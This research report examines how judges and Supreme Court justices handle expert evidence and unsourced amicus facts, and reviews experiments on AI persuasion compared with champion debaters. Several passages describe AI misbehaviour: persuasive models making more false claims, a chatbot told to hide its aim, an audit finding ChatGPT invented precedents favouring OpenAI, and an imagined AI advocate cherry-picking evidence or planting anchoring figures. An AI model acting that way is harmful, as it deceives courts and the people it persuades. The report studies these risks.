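Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Most supported the gatekeeping role, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to disprove a scientific theory by testing, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Of the four *Daubert* factors, these two demand the most scientific understanding. The judges had to explain the terms without preparation, so they might have done better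 with a brief and time to read it. The interviews are also about 25 years old.

Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges' decisions more directly in 2000. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a sexual harassment case about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one that lacked a control group, contained a confound, or let the experimenter's expectations influence the results. The flaws did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony. In 2019, Kovera and Jacqueline Austin Chorn found that judges were also likely to admit a psychologist's testimony about a student's intelligence whether or not the test behind it was reliable.

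The judges' errors are more serious because jurors in the mock trials missed some of the same flaws. If neither the judge nor the jury recognises a confound, the study can be admitted and then influence the verdict. Real judges have one advantage over those in the experiments, since they can question the expert at a hearing and read the other side's objections.

However, a judge may not learn much from human lawyers' objections. When Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same harassment case, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the psychologist, and the quality of her study did not affect their answers. AI advocates could write better objections and better replies, but the judge would still have to decide which side was right.

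Few judges have a scientific background. Hans cites the legal scholar Christa Laser's finding that 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology. A physics degree would not necessarily help a judge assess a study of cancer in mice, but it might make a term such as "error rate" more familiar.

Judges' own views also affect how they rate research. In an experiment that Hans describes, law students and state judges assessed studies relevant to the death penalty, including research on whether it deters crime. They rated studies higher when the results agreed with their views. An advocate who knew a judge's views could exploit this by choosing which studies to present.

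### Judges' reasoning errors

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, two law professors and a federal magistrate judge, have run the most extensive experiments on judges' reasoning. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), they gave written problems to 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference.

One problem had the same structure as the DNA evidence in the mock robbery trial. A barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures a passer-by. The chance that a barrel will break loose is 90% if workers secure the barrels carelessly and 1% if they secure them properly. They are careless one time in 1,000. The judges had to choose a range for the probability that carelessness caused the accident.

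In 100,000 cases, workers would be careless in 100, and a barrel would break loose in 90 of those. They would be careful in the other 99,900, and a barrel would still break loose in 999. Carelessness is therefore to blame for 90 of the 1,089 accidents, or about 8%. About 41% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. Another 40% chose 76 to 100%, apparently through the same confusion as in the prosecutor's fallacy.

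In another problem, closer to advocacy, judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Half of them first ruled on a motion in which the defendant argued that the case did not belong in federal court because it was worth less than the $75,000 minimum. The injuries were so severe that the argument was plainly wrong, and almost all the judges rejected it. Yet the argument reduced the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 among judges who never saw the motion to $882,000 among those who ruled on it.

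This effect, called anchoring, weakens any defence of judges that rests on their ability to spot a bad argument, because these judges spotted one and were influenced by it anyway. A written exercise at a conference probably exaggerates the effect, because a real judge would have medical bills and earlier awards to work from. But an AI advocate could include many such numbers in its filings, each with some legitimate purpose.

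In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the same researchers gave 252 Florida trial judges a three-question test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, similar to the scores of students at many American universities.

### What training and experience improve

Guthrie and his colleagues later tested administrative law judges, who hear narrow categories of dispute such as benefit claims, and found that they made much the same errors as general trial judges. Specialising in one kind of case therefore does not seem to be enough to prevent these errors.

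Judges did better at some tasks that the law had structured. When people know that a police search found drugs, they tend to think the police had good reason to search. In several experiments, however, judges ruled on a search's legality in much the same way whether or not they knew what it had found. The researchers suggest that the detailed law on searches guides judges away from their intuitions. That is encouraging for familiar questions, but judges would have no comparable body of precedent to help them assess a new method of reconstructing fires.

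Members of the federal rules committee have argued that judges will improve with practice. When the committee discussed faked recordings, its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, favoured having judges decide, partly because they are repeat players who gain experience, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. But practice mainly helps people who find out when they were wrong. A judge who admits a flawed study will rarely learn that it was flawed, because the parties settle or the jury gives a verdict without reasons.

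The evidence for formal training is better. In 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that psychology graduate students became much better at statistical reasoning over two years, while law students did not. A judge cannot spend two years studying psychology, but a shorter course may still be useful. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011) found that losing parties were less likely to appeal antitrust rulings by judges trained in basic economics. Those judges may have been more able or more interested to begin with, and a ruling that nobody appeals can still be wrong.

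Knowledge can also make people better at defending what they already believe. Hans cites a study in which people with more scientific literacy were more biased when they evaluated information about climate change.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents the AI's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

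The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the same reliability requirements as that testimony. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers.

Of the 59 comments on proposed Rule 707, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules counted 3 that supported it without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument in favour, that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department, the only committee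 member to vote against publication, argued that Rule 702 was sufficient and the problem was speculative.

Whether parties already offer AI evidence without an expert depends partly on the kind of AI. A witness in the committee's *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without one. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts can be right, because facial recognition and similar programs reached the courts well before chatbots did.

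Other critics thought the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favours business defendants, argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence by giving them a way to do so without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that the existing rules already allow this. Roth's reply seems legally sufficient, but a rule that describes the option could still lead more parties to use it.

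The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 to address some of these objections. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances other proof would be enough, such as tests showing a low error rate.

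The draft says judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely makes mistakes. When one judge objected to putting unexplained conclusions before a jury, Capra compared them to a police dog's. Nobody knows how the dog reaches its conclusion, but a court can learn that it has been right 800 times. The committee's agenda book also describes a program that did well at identifying horses in photographs because it had learned to look for a copyright tag that appeared only on the pictures of horses. A good test record is therefore reassuring only if the real case resembles the test cases.

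Testing of this kind partly addresses the problem of the bakery reconstruction that nobody can follow. The judge could ask how the program performed on 200 fires with known causes, without checking its thousands of calculations. But a program's error rate doesn't show how an advocate chose that program. Suppose the wiring started the fire, and the owner's AI tries ten programs, each of which wrongly identifies an appliance as the cause in 3% of such fires. If their errors are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will identify an appliance, such as the refrigerator, as the cause. The owner could then present that program's excellent record without mentioning the other nine.

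If the judge admits the evidence, jurors will have to weigh a conclusion they cannot cross-examine. The explanatory note in the agenda book suggested telling them not to assume that machine output was reliable "or unreliable". The May revision kept only the warning not to assume it was reliable. That warning might lead jurors to discount good and bad output alike. Opposing experts had a similar effect on jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment.

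Rule 707 is not in force as of late 2026 and may never be. In May the committee declined to advance the revised draft and asked technology experts for advice first. The draft would also need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met again in Boston on 15 October and heard a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence.

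Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to AI statements. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and under his proposal it would also cover what an AI told them. Judges could then use the existing exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law was suitable, because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Neither proposal would regulate an AI that helps a lawyer argue from evidence the judge has already admitted.

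### Help from experts and AI tools

Rule 706 lets federal judges appoint their own expert, whom both sides may question, but judges rarely use it. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges in the early 1990s for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Only about 20% had appointed an expert, and roughly half of those had done so just once. Many judges were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the case, or realised too late that they needed help.

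Judges who appointed experts almost always made decisions consistent with the expert's advice. This may be because the advice was good, but the expert may also have in effect decided the technical question. Mock jurors in Cooper's project did not automatically defer to appointed experts, so such experts may influence a judge much more than a jury.

The best-known example comes from thousands of lawsuits that blamed silicone breast implants for disease. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. After about two years, they reported that the research did not establish a link between implants and connective tissue diseases. An Institute of Medicine review reached a similar conclusion in 1999. Such a panel can resist clever advocacy because its members know the field, but few ordinary cases could justify the time and expense.

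A judge can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains the science in private and does not testify. This is quicker, but the parties may never learn what the adviser said, in which case they cannot correct any mistakes. Tutorials are more open. In patent cases especially, judges often ask the two sides to teach them the technology before arguing about it. But the teachers are still advocates, and an AI could prepare a tutorial that made its client's later arguments seem obvious. A neutral teacher, or a single presentation agreed on by both sides, would reduce that risk.

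AI tools could give every judge some of this help at little cost. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in a separate opinion and suggested that they could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. Less careful use has led to errors in rulings. In 2025, two federal trial judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations or other errors, and later told the Senate that staff members had used AI to draft them.

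Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading specialised legal research tools in 2024 and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The results are two years old, and the questions tested legal research, not the assessment of expert evidence.

An AI tool would help a judge most by finding something the judge can check. It might notice that a study asked one group about central details and another about minor ones, and most judges could confirm this by reading the study. If the tool reports only that a long reconstruction is sound, the judge has to trust that report. The judge would also have to tell both parties about any new objection and let them respond, or risk the error for which the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in *Clark v. Sweeney*. If the judge's tool and a party's advocate run on the same model, they may miss the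 same errors, so the tool could approve an argument for the same mistaken reason that the advocate made it.

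## Unverified facts from briefs in Supreme Court opinions

Courts screen expert evidence only from witnesses at a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court also takes facts from written briefs, which are filed after the trial, and nobody cross-examines their authors. The justices are among the ablest judges in the United States and have talented clerks, so their opinions are a good test of how judges handle factual claims without the usual safeguards.

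### How general facts avoid the rules of evidence

Many of these facts come from amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which are written arguments from people or groups who are not parties to the case. In *The Trouble With Amicus Facts* (2014), the law professor Allison Orr Larsen explains that the early English amicus was a neutral lawyer who happened to be in the courtroom and told the judge about a relevant case. Modern amici are mostly interest groups that want one side to win, and their names don't always make this obvious. For example, the American College of Pediatricians is a socially conservative group whose founders opposed adoption by gay couples. A judge could easily confuse it with the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supports such adoptions.

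In the 1940s the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis distinguished facts about the parties to a case from general facts about the world. Lawyers call the first kind "adjudicative" and the second "legislative", although a legislative fact need not come from a legislature. The time of a murder victim's death is an adjudicative fact. A court deciding how severely states may punish children might need a legislative fact, such as the age at which the adolescent brain matures.

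A judge may accept a fact about the parties without proof only if it is beyond reasonable dispute. The evidence rules set no such limit on general facts. Experts can testify about them at trial, but the Supreme Court may also take them straight from a brief. This freedom makes sense because the Court's rulings affect the whole country. It would be strange to decide whether states may keep violent video games from children based only on the research that two litigants happened to present.

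### What the justices cite

Larsen examined all 606 citations of amicus briefs in Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013 and picked out those that supported a factual claim, meaning one that evidence could in theory disprove. Her follow-up, *Research Results to present at Protecting Science in the Courts* (2019), covers October 2013 to the end of 2018.

| | 2008–2013 | 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
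| Citations of amicus briefs | 606 | 548 |
| Citations for a factual claim | 124 (20%) | 277 (51%) |
| Factual claims that neither party contested | 72% | 93% |
| Factual claims with the brief as the only authority | 61% | 63% |

In the second period, only 15 of the 277 factual citations came with evidence from the trial record. Liberal and conservative justices both relied on briefs in this way, more often in majority opinions than in dissents. Other courts are more cautious. From 2008 to 2013, the supreme courts of all fifty states together cited amicus briefs for facts only 56 times.

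These figures don't measure how often the claims were wrong. In the second period, the justices cited briefs most often for history or for how common a practice was, and the parties may have left many of these claims unchallenged because they were true. Citing only the brief also doesn't prove that nobody looked further, since a clerk can follow the brief's footnotes.

Larsen traced some of these citations herself. In a 2009 dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts cited a brief for examples of spending in judicial elections that had hurt the candidate it was meant to help. The brief cited a law review article, which cited an email that only the article's author had. Other briefs relied on research from interested parties. Texaco paid for a study of how punitive damages had grown, and the Washington Legal Foundation published it in November 1992, the month the Court agreed to hear a case on the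 subject. The foundation then cited the study in its brief.

A published source can also misrepresent its field. In a 2007 abortion case, Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted he could find no reliable data, but wrote that some women regret an abortion and may suffer severe depression. He cited a brief that drew on David Reardon, an anti-abortion campaigner whose research the main professional bodies in psychology and medicine had disputed. The opinion did not mention their objections.

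### One figure from brief to opinion

In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), scientists at a NASA laboratory challenged the government's background checks. One form asked about treatment for drug use, and another asked former landlords whether they knew anything adverse about the employee's "mental or emotional stability". Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Court upheld the questions. He described them as part of a standard check "used by millions of private employers", and supported this by quoting an amicus brief's statement that more than 88% of American companies run background checks on their employees.

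The brief came from trade groups for private investigators and background-check companies. They gave the 88% figure, without a source, in the passage where they introduced themselves. Larsen pointed this out in 2014. ProPublica's *Supreme Court Errors Are Not Hard to Find* (2017) recounts what happened when reporters later asked the association responsible where the figure came from. The association first named a survey of human resources managers, but the survey did not contain the figure, and the association had been using the figure in its lobbying nine months before the survey was run. It then said it had seen preliminary results, but the survey's publisher had no record of any. Next it said it had combined two questions, but one of them was not in the survey. It finally conceded that it could not say where the number came from.

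Even an accurate statistic would have proved little, because a company that looks up criminal records does not necessarily ask a landlord about someone's emotional stability. But the opinion also relied on the long history of federal background checks and on the privacy law that protected the answers, so the government would probably have won without the statistic.

Elsewhere in the same opinion, the Court followed the principle of party presentation and declined to decide whether the Constitution protects this kind of privacy, because nobody had argued the question. The justices were less careful about the number, which had not been tested.

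### Errors with other origins

ProPublica also checked 83 randomly chosen majority opinions from 2011 to 2015. It found seven errors in the 24 that relied on general facts. ProPublica acknowledges that the sample is too small to give an error rate for the Court.

It describes six errors in detail and traces only one, the 88% figure, to an amicus brief. Kennedy wrote that only "a handful" of states forbid first cousins to marry, when half do. Roberts took voter registration rates from a Senate report that had counted Hispanic people, including many who were not citizens, as white voters. Barring interest groups from filing briefs would not have prevented either mistake.

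The most instructive error is in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), on whether police may search a car because a dog has signalled that it smells drugs. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, trusted dogs that had passed controlled tests, where "you should know whether you have a false positive", and cited the guidelines of an expert working group. But the largest certifying bodies did not test for false alarms. One had each dog search seven areas, four of which contained drugs. The dog had to find at least three of the four, and false alarms did not affect its score, so a dog that signalled everywhere would have passed.

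Kagan had quoted a real document, so a clerk who checked the quotation would have found nothing wrong. The Court needed to know how the tests worked in practice, which a defence expert could have explained at trial. Mock jurors showed the same kind of gap when they understood a study's procedure but missed its flaw.

### The defence of amicus facts

Many judges value these briefs. Justice Stephen Breyer said they help make judges "not experts but educated lay persons". Without them, the Court may rely on unsupported claims of its own. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), it cited nothing when it described the distress that an unwanted child may bring, and Davis complained in 1987 that a court without information usually guesses. If a partisan brief has footnotes, critics can at least check them.

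Defenders add that the opposing party can usually answer an amicus in its next brief, since the amicus must file within seven days of the party it supports. Larsen argues that this protection has become weak because lawyers have limited space and do not know which claims will interest the justices. If they attack a doubtful statistic, they may draw attention to a brief the justices would otherwise have ignored. Her figures support this, since the parties contested 28% of the factual claims in the first period and only 7% in the second.

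A more sceptical defence is that bad facts do little harm because justices decide first and look for facts afterwards. Larsen judged that 97 of the 124 factual citations in her first study helped answer a question the justice had to resolve. The strictest of three readers put the number at 75. These counts describe how the justices explained their votes, so they don't show whether the facts influenced those votes.

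Research on the influence of amicus briefs is divided. Paul Collins and colleagues used plagiarism-detection software and found that majority opinions systematically borrow language from these briefs, especially from the government's and from those in clear, plain English. Collins's earlier work found that the briefs had only a marginal effect on who wins. James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck suggested that briefs repeating a party's arguments do better than those that only add new ones. Together these results suggest that briefs influence what opinions say more than who wins, and a justice who has already decided may still borrow a well-written paragraph.

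The wording of an opinion matters because lower courts follow it. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the government told the Court that it had a policy of helping deported immigrants return if they later won their appeals. The Court relied on this claim in ruling that deportation was not in itself an irreparable harm. Immigration lawyers sued for the evidence, and the government admitted that it had no consistent practice of helping people return. By then, lower courts had changed their rulings to follow the decision. The false claim came from a party, whose lawyers are the most trusted of those who appear before the Court.

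### What AI changes

The justices already receive more briefs than they can check. Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court* counts 8,263 amicus briefs in 535 cases that the Court had agreed to hear in its 2017 through 2025 terms, or about 15 per case. Three quarters of the organisations and individuals who led a brief, before or after the Court agreed to hear the case, did so only once, so the justices cannot judge most of them by their record. Trial judges can face the same problem. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in New York accepted 56 amicus briefs in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

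These counts do not show how many of the briefs AI helped to write. Specialist lawyers were coordinating such campaigns before AI could help. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes how these lawyers "wrangle" suitable groups into filing and "whisper" to them so that their messages fit together. An AI could do this for many more cases and draft a different brief for each group. It could also read everything a justice had written and work out which sources that justice trusts. The justices differed in Larsen's second count, where Kennedy cited amicus briefs for facts in 41 of 63 citations and Justice Clarence Thomas did so in 13 of 43.

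AI also makes supporting research cheaper to produce. Texaco needed employees and a law firm to write its study. An AI could analyse public data in dozens of ways, and its client could publish only the analysis that helped its case, even though every number in it was correct. If justices are more likely to adopt language from clearly written briefs, AI can give that advantage to everyone, including groups with weak evidence.

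AI also makes checking faster. If each of 56 briefs made 30 factual claims and a clerk spent 20 minutes on each claim, the work would take 560 hours. An AI could do much of it in a day. It would easily detect that the 88% figure had no source, and it could find the mistake about cousins by checking a list of state marriage laws. It would be less likely to catch the problem with the dogs, because it would have to look beyond the quoted guidelines and examine what certification tests measure.

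An AI checker can also be wrong. *Claude checks ChatGPT's review of 56 amicus briefs* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents Claude's audit of ChatGPT's work on the OpenAI case. According to the audit, ChatGPT covered fewer than half of the briefs and misdescribed or invented several precedents, and most of the errors favoured OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft. This is a single anecdote, and the audit also needs checking because a competitor of OpenAI makes Claude.

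### Proposals and rules

Larsen proposed that every factual claim in an amicus brief should rest on publicly available data, and that amici should disclose when they have paid for a study they cite. The first requirement would have kept out the 88% figure, and software could now enforce it at little expense. Neither requirement would stop a group from citing only the studies that suit it. To address this, Larsen suggested letting the parties send the Court a short letter about unreliable sources, separate from their main briefs, and requiring the justices to answer contrary evidence that could change the result. The letter seems especially useful if AI can find the weak claims, because lawyers could then expose them without giving up space for legal argument.

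The Court could instead employ its own researchers. Davis wanted a service like the one that answers questions for Congress, and the law professor John Pfaff called for technical help after ProPublica's findings, according to *Supreme Court can 'botch the truth,' review finds* in the ABA Journal. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg objected that a research service would suggest the justices were writing laws. But the justices already rely on general facts when they make rules, and a research staff would only make this more visible. A more practical worry is that, unless the Court published the research, the parties might never see the staff's mistakes, as with a judge's private technical adviser.

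Official reform has focused on who pays for amicus briefs and how many courts receive. It concerns Rule 29, which applies to the federal courts of appeals but not the Supreme Court. According to *Federal Rules*, from the trial lawyers' association AAJ, the original proposal would no longer have let groups file just because all the parties consented, and would have discouraged repetitive briefs and required more financial disclosure. *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025) describes a retreat from that proposal after nearly six years of work and more than 400 comment letters. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules restored filing by consent.

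The judiciary sent the weakened package to the Supreme Court in September 2025 and then withdrew it. *Amicus proposals scrapped* (2026) reports that the committee voted unanimously in April 2026 to drop a key part of the disclosure rule because senior judges feared for the privacy of advocacy groups and their members. The committee's May 2026 report listed a revised package for final approval. The disclosure rules cover the money behind a brief, not the evidence in it, so even the original version would not have required the background-check association to give the source of its 88% figure.

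## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

AI can fill briefs with more factual claims than a court has time to check. Recent experiments suggest that AI is persuasive largely because it makes so many claims. These experiments used conversations about politics, quiz questions and conspiracy theories. They didn't involve lawyers or legal cases, but they are still the most direct evidence on whether AI can already argue better than skilled people.

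### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test, a set of four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which one they had, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

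| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The skilled persuaders had strong incentives and time to prepare. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better on all ten issues. No individual debater or member of the public beat AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

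In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

If champion debaters count as the best human advocates, AI is already a superhuman advocate in one narrow setting, text conversations between strangers. Nobody has run the same experiment with trial lawyers.

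### Quantity of information

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the humans. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and learned how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

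Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and delivered them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their enjoyment fell too, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information.

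This is probably right for ordinary AI against ordinary chat partners, but the number of claims does not explain everything. An increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. They tied with an AI that made about 12, so either their claims were more persuasive on average or they persuaded people in some other way. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

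Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, give another reason to doubt that making more claims is always more persuasive. They had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, which reduced belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing the AI to be brief halved its word count and reduced its claims from about 26 to 18, without detectably weakening the effect. Instructing it to avoid facts and reasoning cut the effect to 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences, but it suggests that a few relevant facts may be enough to change a specific factual belief. Extra claims may help more with opinions on public policy, which depend on many considerations.

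Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, quantity is a peripheral cue, and an advocate could win with a long list of weak points. The data do not distinguish between the three.

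### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An earlier study by the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined whether persuasive AI is also accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate.

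Changes that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to persuade. With the same instruction, the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Models with this combination made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

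The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to produce as many claims as possible includes more false ones. Larger models that had received the same later training were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

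Listeners hardly noticed the false claims, which is more worrying for a tribunal. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Participants also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. McAuliff and Duckworth found the same lack of sensitivity in mock jurors, but to flawed studies rather than false statements.

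Courts have some protection that the participants lacked, because an advocate must argue from the evidence in the case and an opponent can object to an invented fact. But in a typical conversation with the most persuasive AI, the opponent would have to find six or seven false claims among 22. Supreme Court justices accepted the unsourced 88% figure about background checks when it was a single sentence in a brief.

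### When people know that the advocate is partisan

Participants in these chats often did not know that their partner had been told to persuade them, whereas jurors know that each lawyer works for one side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this knowledge matters by having 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with the same persuasive chatbot and varying only what they told people about the chatbot.

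With no disclosure, opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference, with a shift of 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their own minds and considered the conversation more manipulative.

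The AI label may have failed because, even without it, at least 98% of participants realised that they were talking to a chatbot. A label could matter more in court, where jurors might hear a human lawyer deliver a speech without knowing that an AI wrote it.

Other experiments found a weaker effect from disclosing the intent to persuade. Costello and colleagues told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and described the conversation to others as a debate. Neither made a detectable difference, and the data make it unlikely that either halved the AI's persuasive effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI promoted sponsored products to shoppers. The share who chose one fell from about 61% to 55.5% when the products were labelled and shoppers were warned, but the drop could be due to chance.

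These results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed to participants that the chatbot was partisan and had been instructed to hide its purpose, which is a better reason for suspicion than partisanship alone. Jurors know only that lawyers are partisan, which should reduce the effect of AI advocacy, but perhaps by much less than half.

None of the disclosure experiments included human persuaders, so nobody knows whether disclosure would shrink AI's persuasive advantage over a human lawyer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also did not test whether people became better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Their participants may have developed the same general doubt that opposing experts produced in Levett and Kovera's mock jurors. Such doubt should also reduce the effect of human advocacy.

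### Opponents and questions

The participants heard no opponent, whereas in a trial the other side's reply should reduce the effect of any one advocate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people became more accurate after hearing two AI advocates but not after hearing one. An opponent's reply may offer less protection when an AI faces a human who cannot answer every point it raises.

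Jurors also cannot converse with an advocate, which removes some of AI's persuasive power. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For another model, the difference was 52%. Costello and colleagues found a smaller difference. In their study, a single message tailored to the participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A closing speech to twelve jurors could not answer each person's reasons as directly.

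But conversation can also help people find the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI argue for a right or wrong answer. In one experiment, among students who never learned the correct answers, an AI that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When the AI only stated an answer, it persuaded them 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, a difference that could be chance. Its explanations or the chance to question it apparently helped people recognise the truth. Jurors hear explanations but cannot press the advocate on a weak point. Judges at oral hearings often can, so they are closer to the people in these experiments and exposed to both the benefits and the risks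 of conversation.

### Time and page limits

Limits on length substantially reduce AI's advantage. A page limit stops an AI from writing five times as much as its opponent, and a human lawyer can spend weeks on a brief, while human debaters in the experiment had a minute and a half per message. The debaters also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, restrictions that a court would not impose. Written advocacy therefore resembles the condition in which AI only tied with the coached debaters.

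An AI that only tied with champions would still be formidable. The slowed AI shifted opinion by about 10 points, roughly twice as much as the random members of the public did, and most litigants cannot hire a champion. Speed would also still help when a lawyer has to respond at once, such as when a witness gives an unexpected answer. And a trial lasting several weeks leaves room for far more than 37 claims, so the trial's limits may be too loose to remove the AI's advantage.

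The experiments tested limits on text messages, not on briefs or speeches. Under a page limit, an AI could use its extra capacity to choose the best points instead of adding more. The AI in the 2026 experiments was instructed to provide information, so those experiments are weak evidence of how well it could select points.

### Speech, deliberation and delay

Much legal argument is oral, and speech limits everyone to about the same pace, which should reduce an AI's advantage in quantity. The 294 words that the AI delivered in under a second would take about two minutes to say aloud. A human lawyer may also gain from standing in front of the jury, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which the same political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

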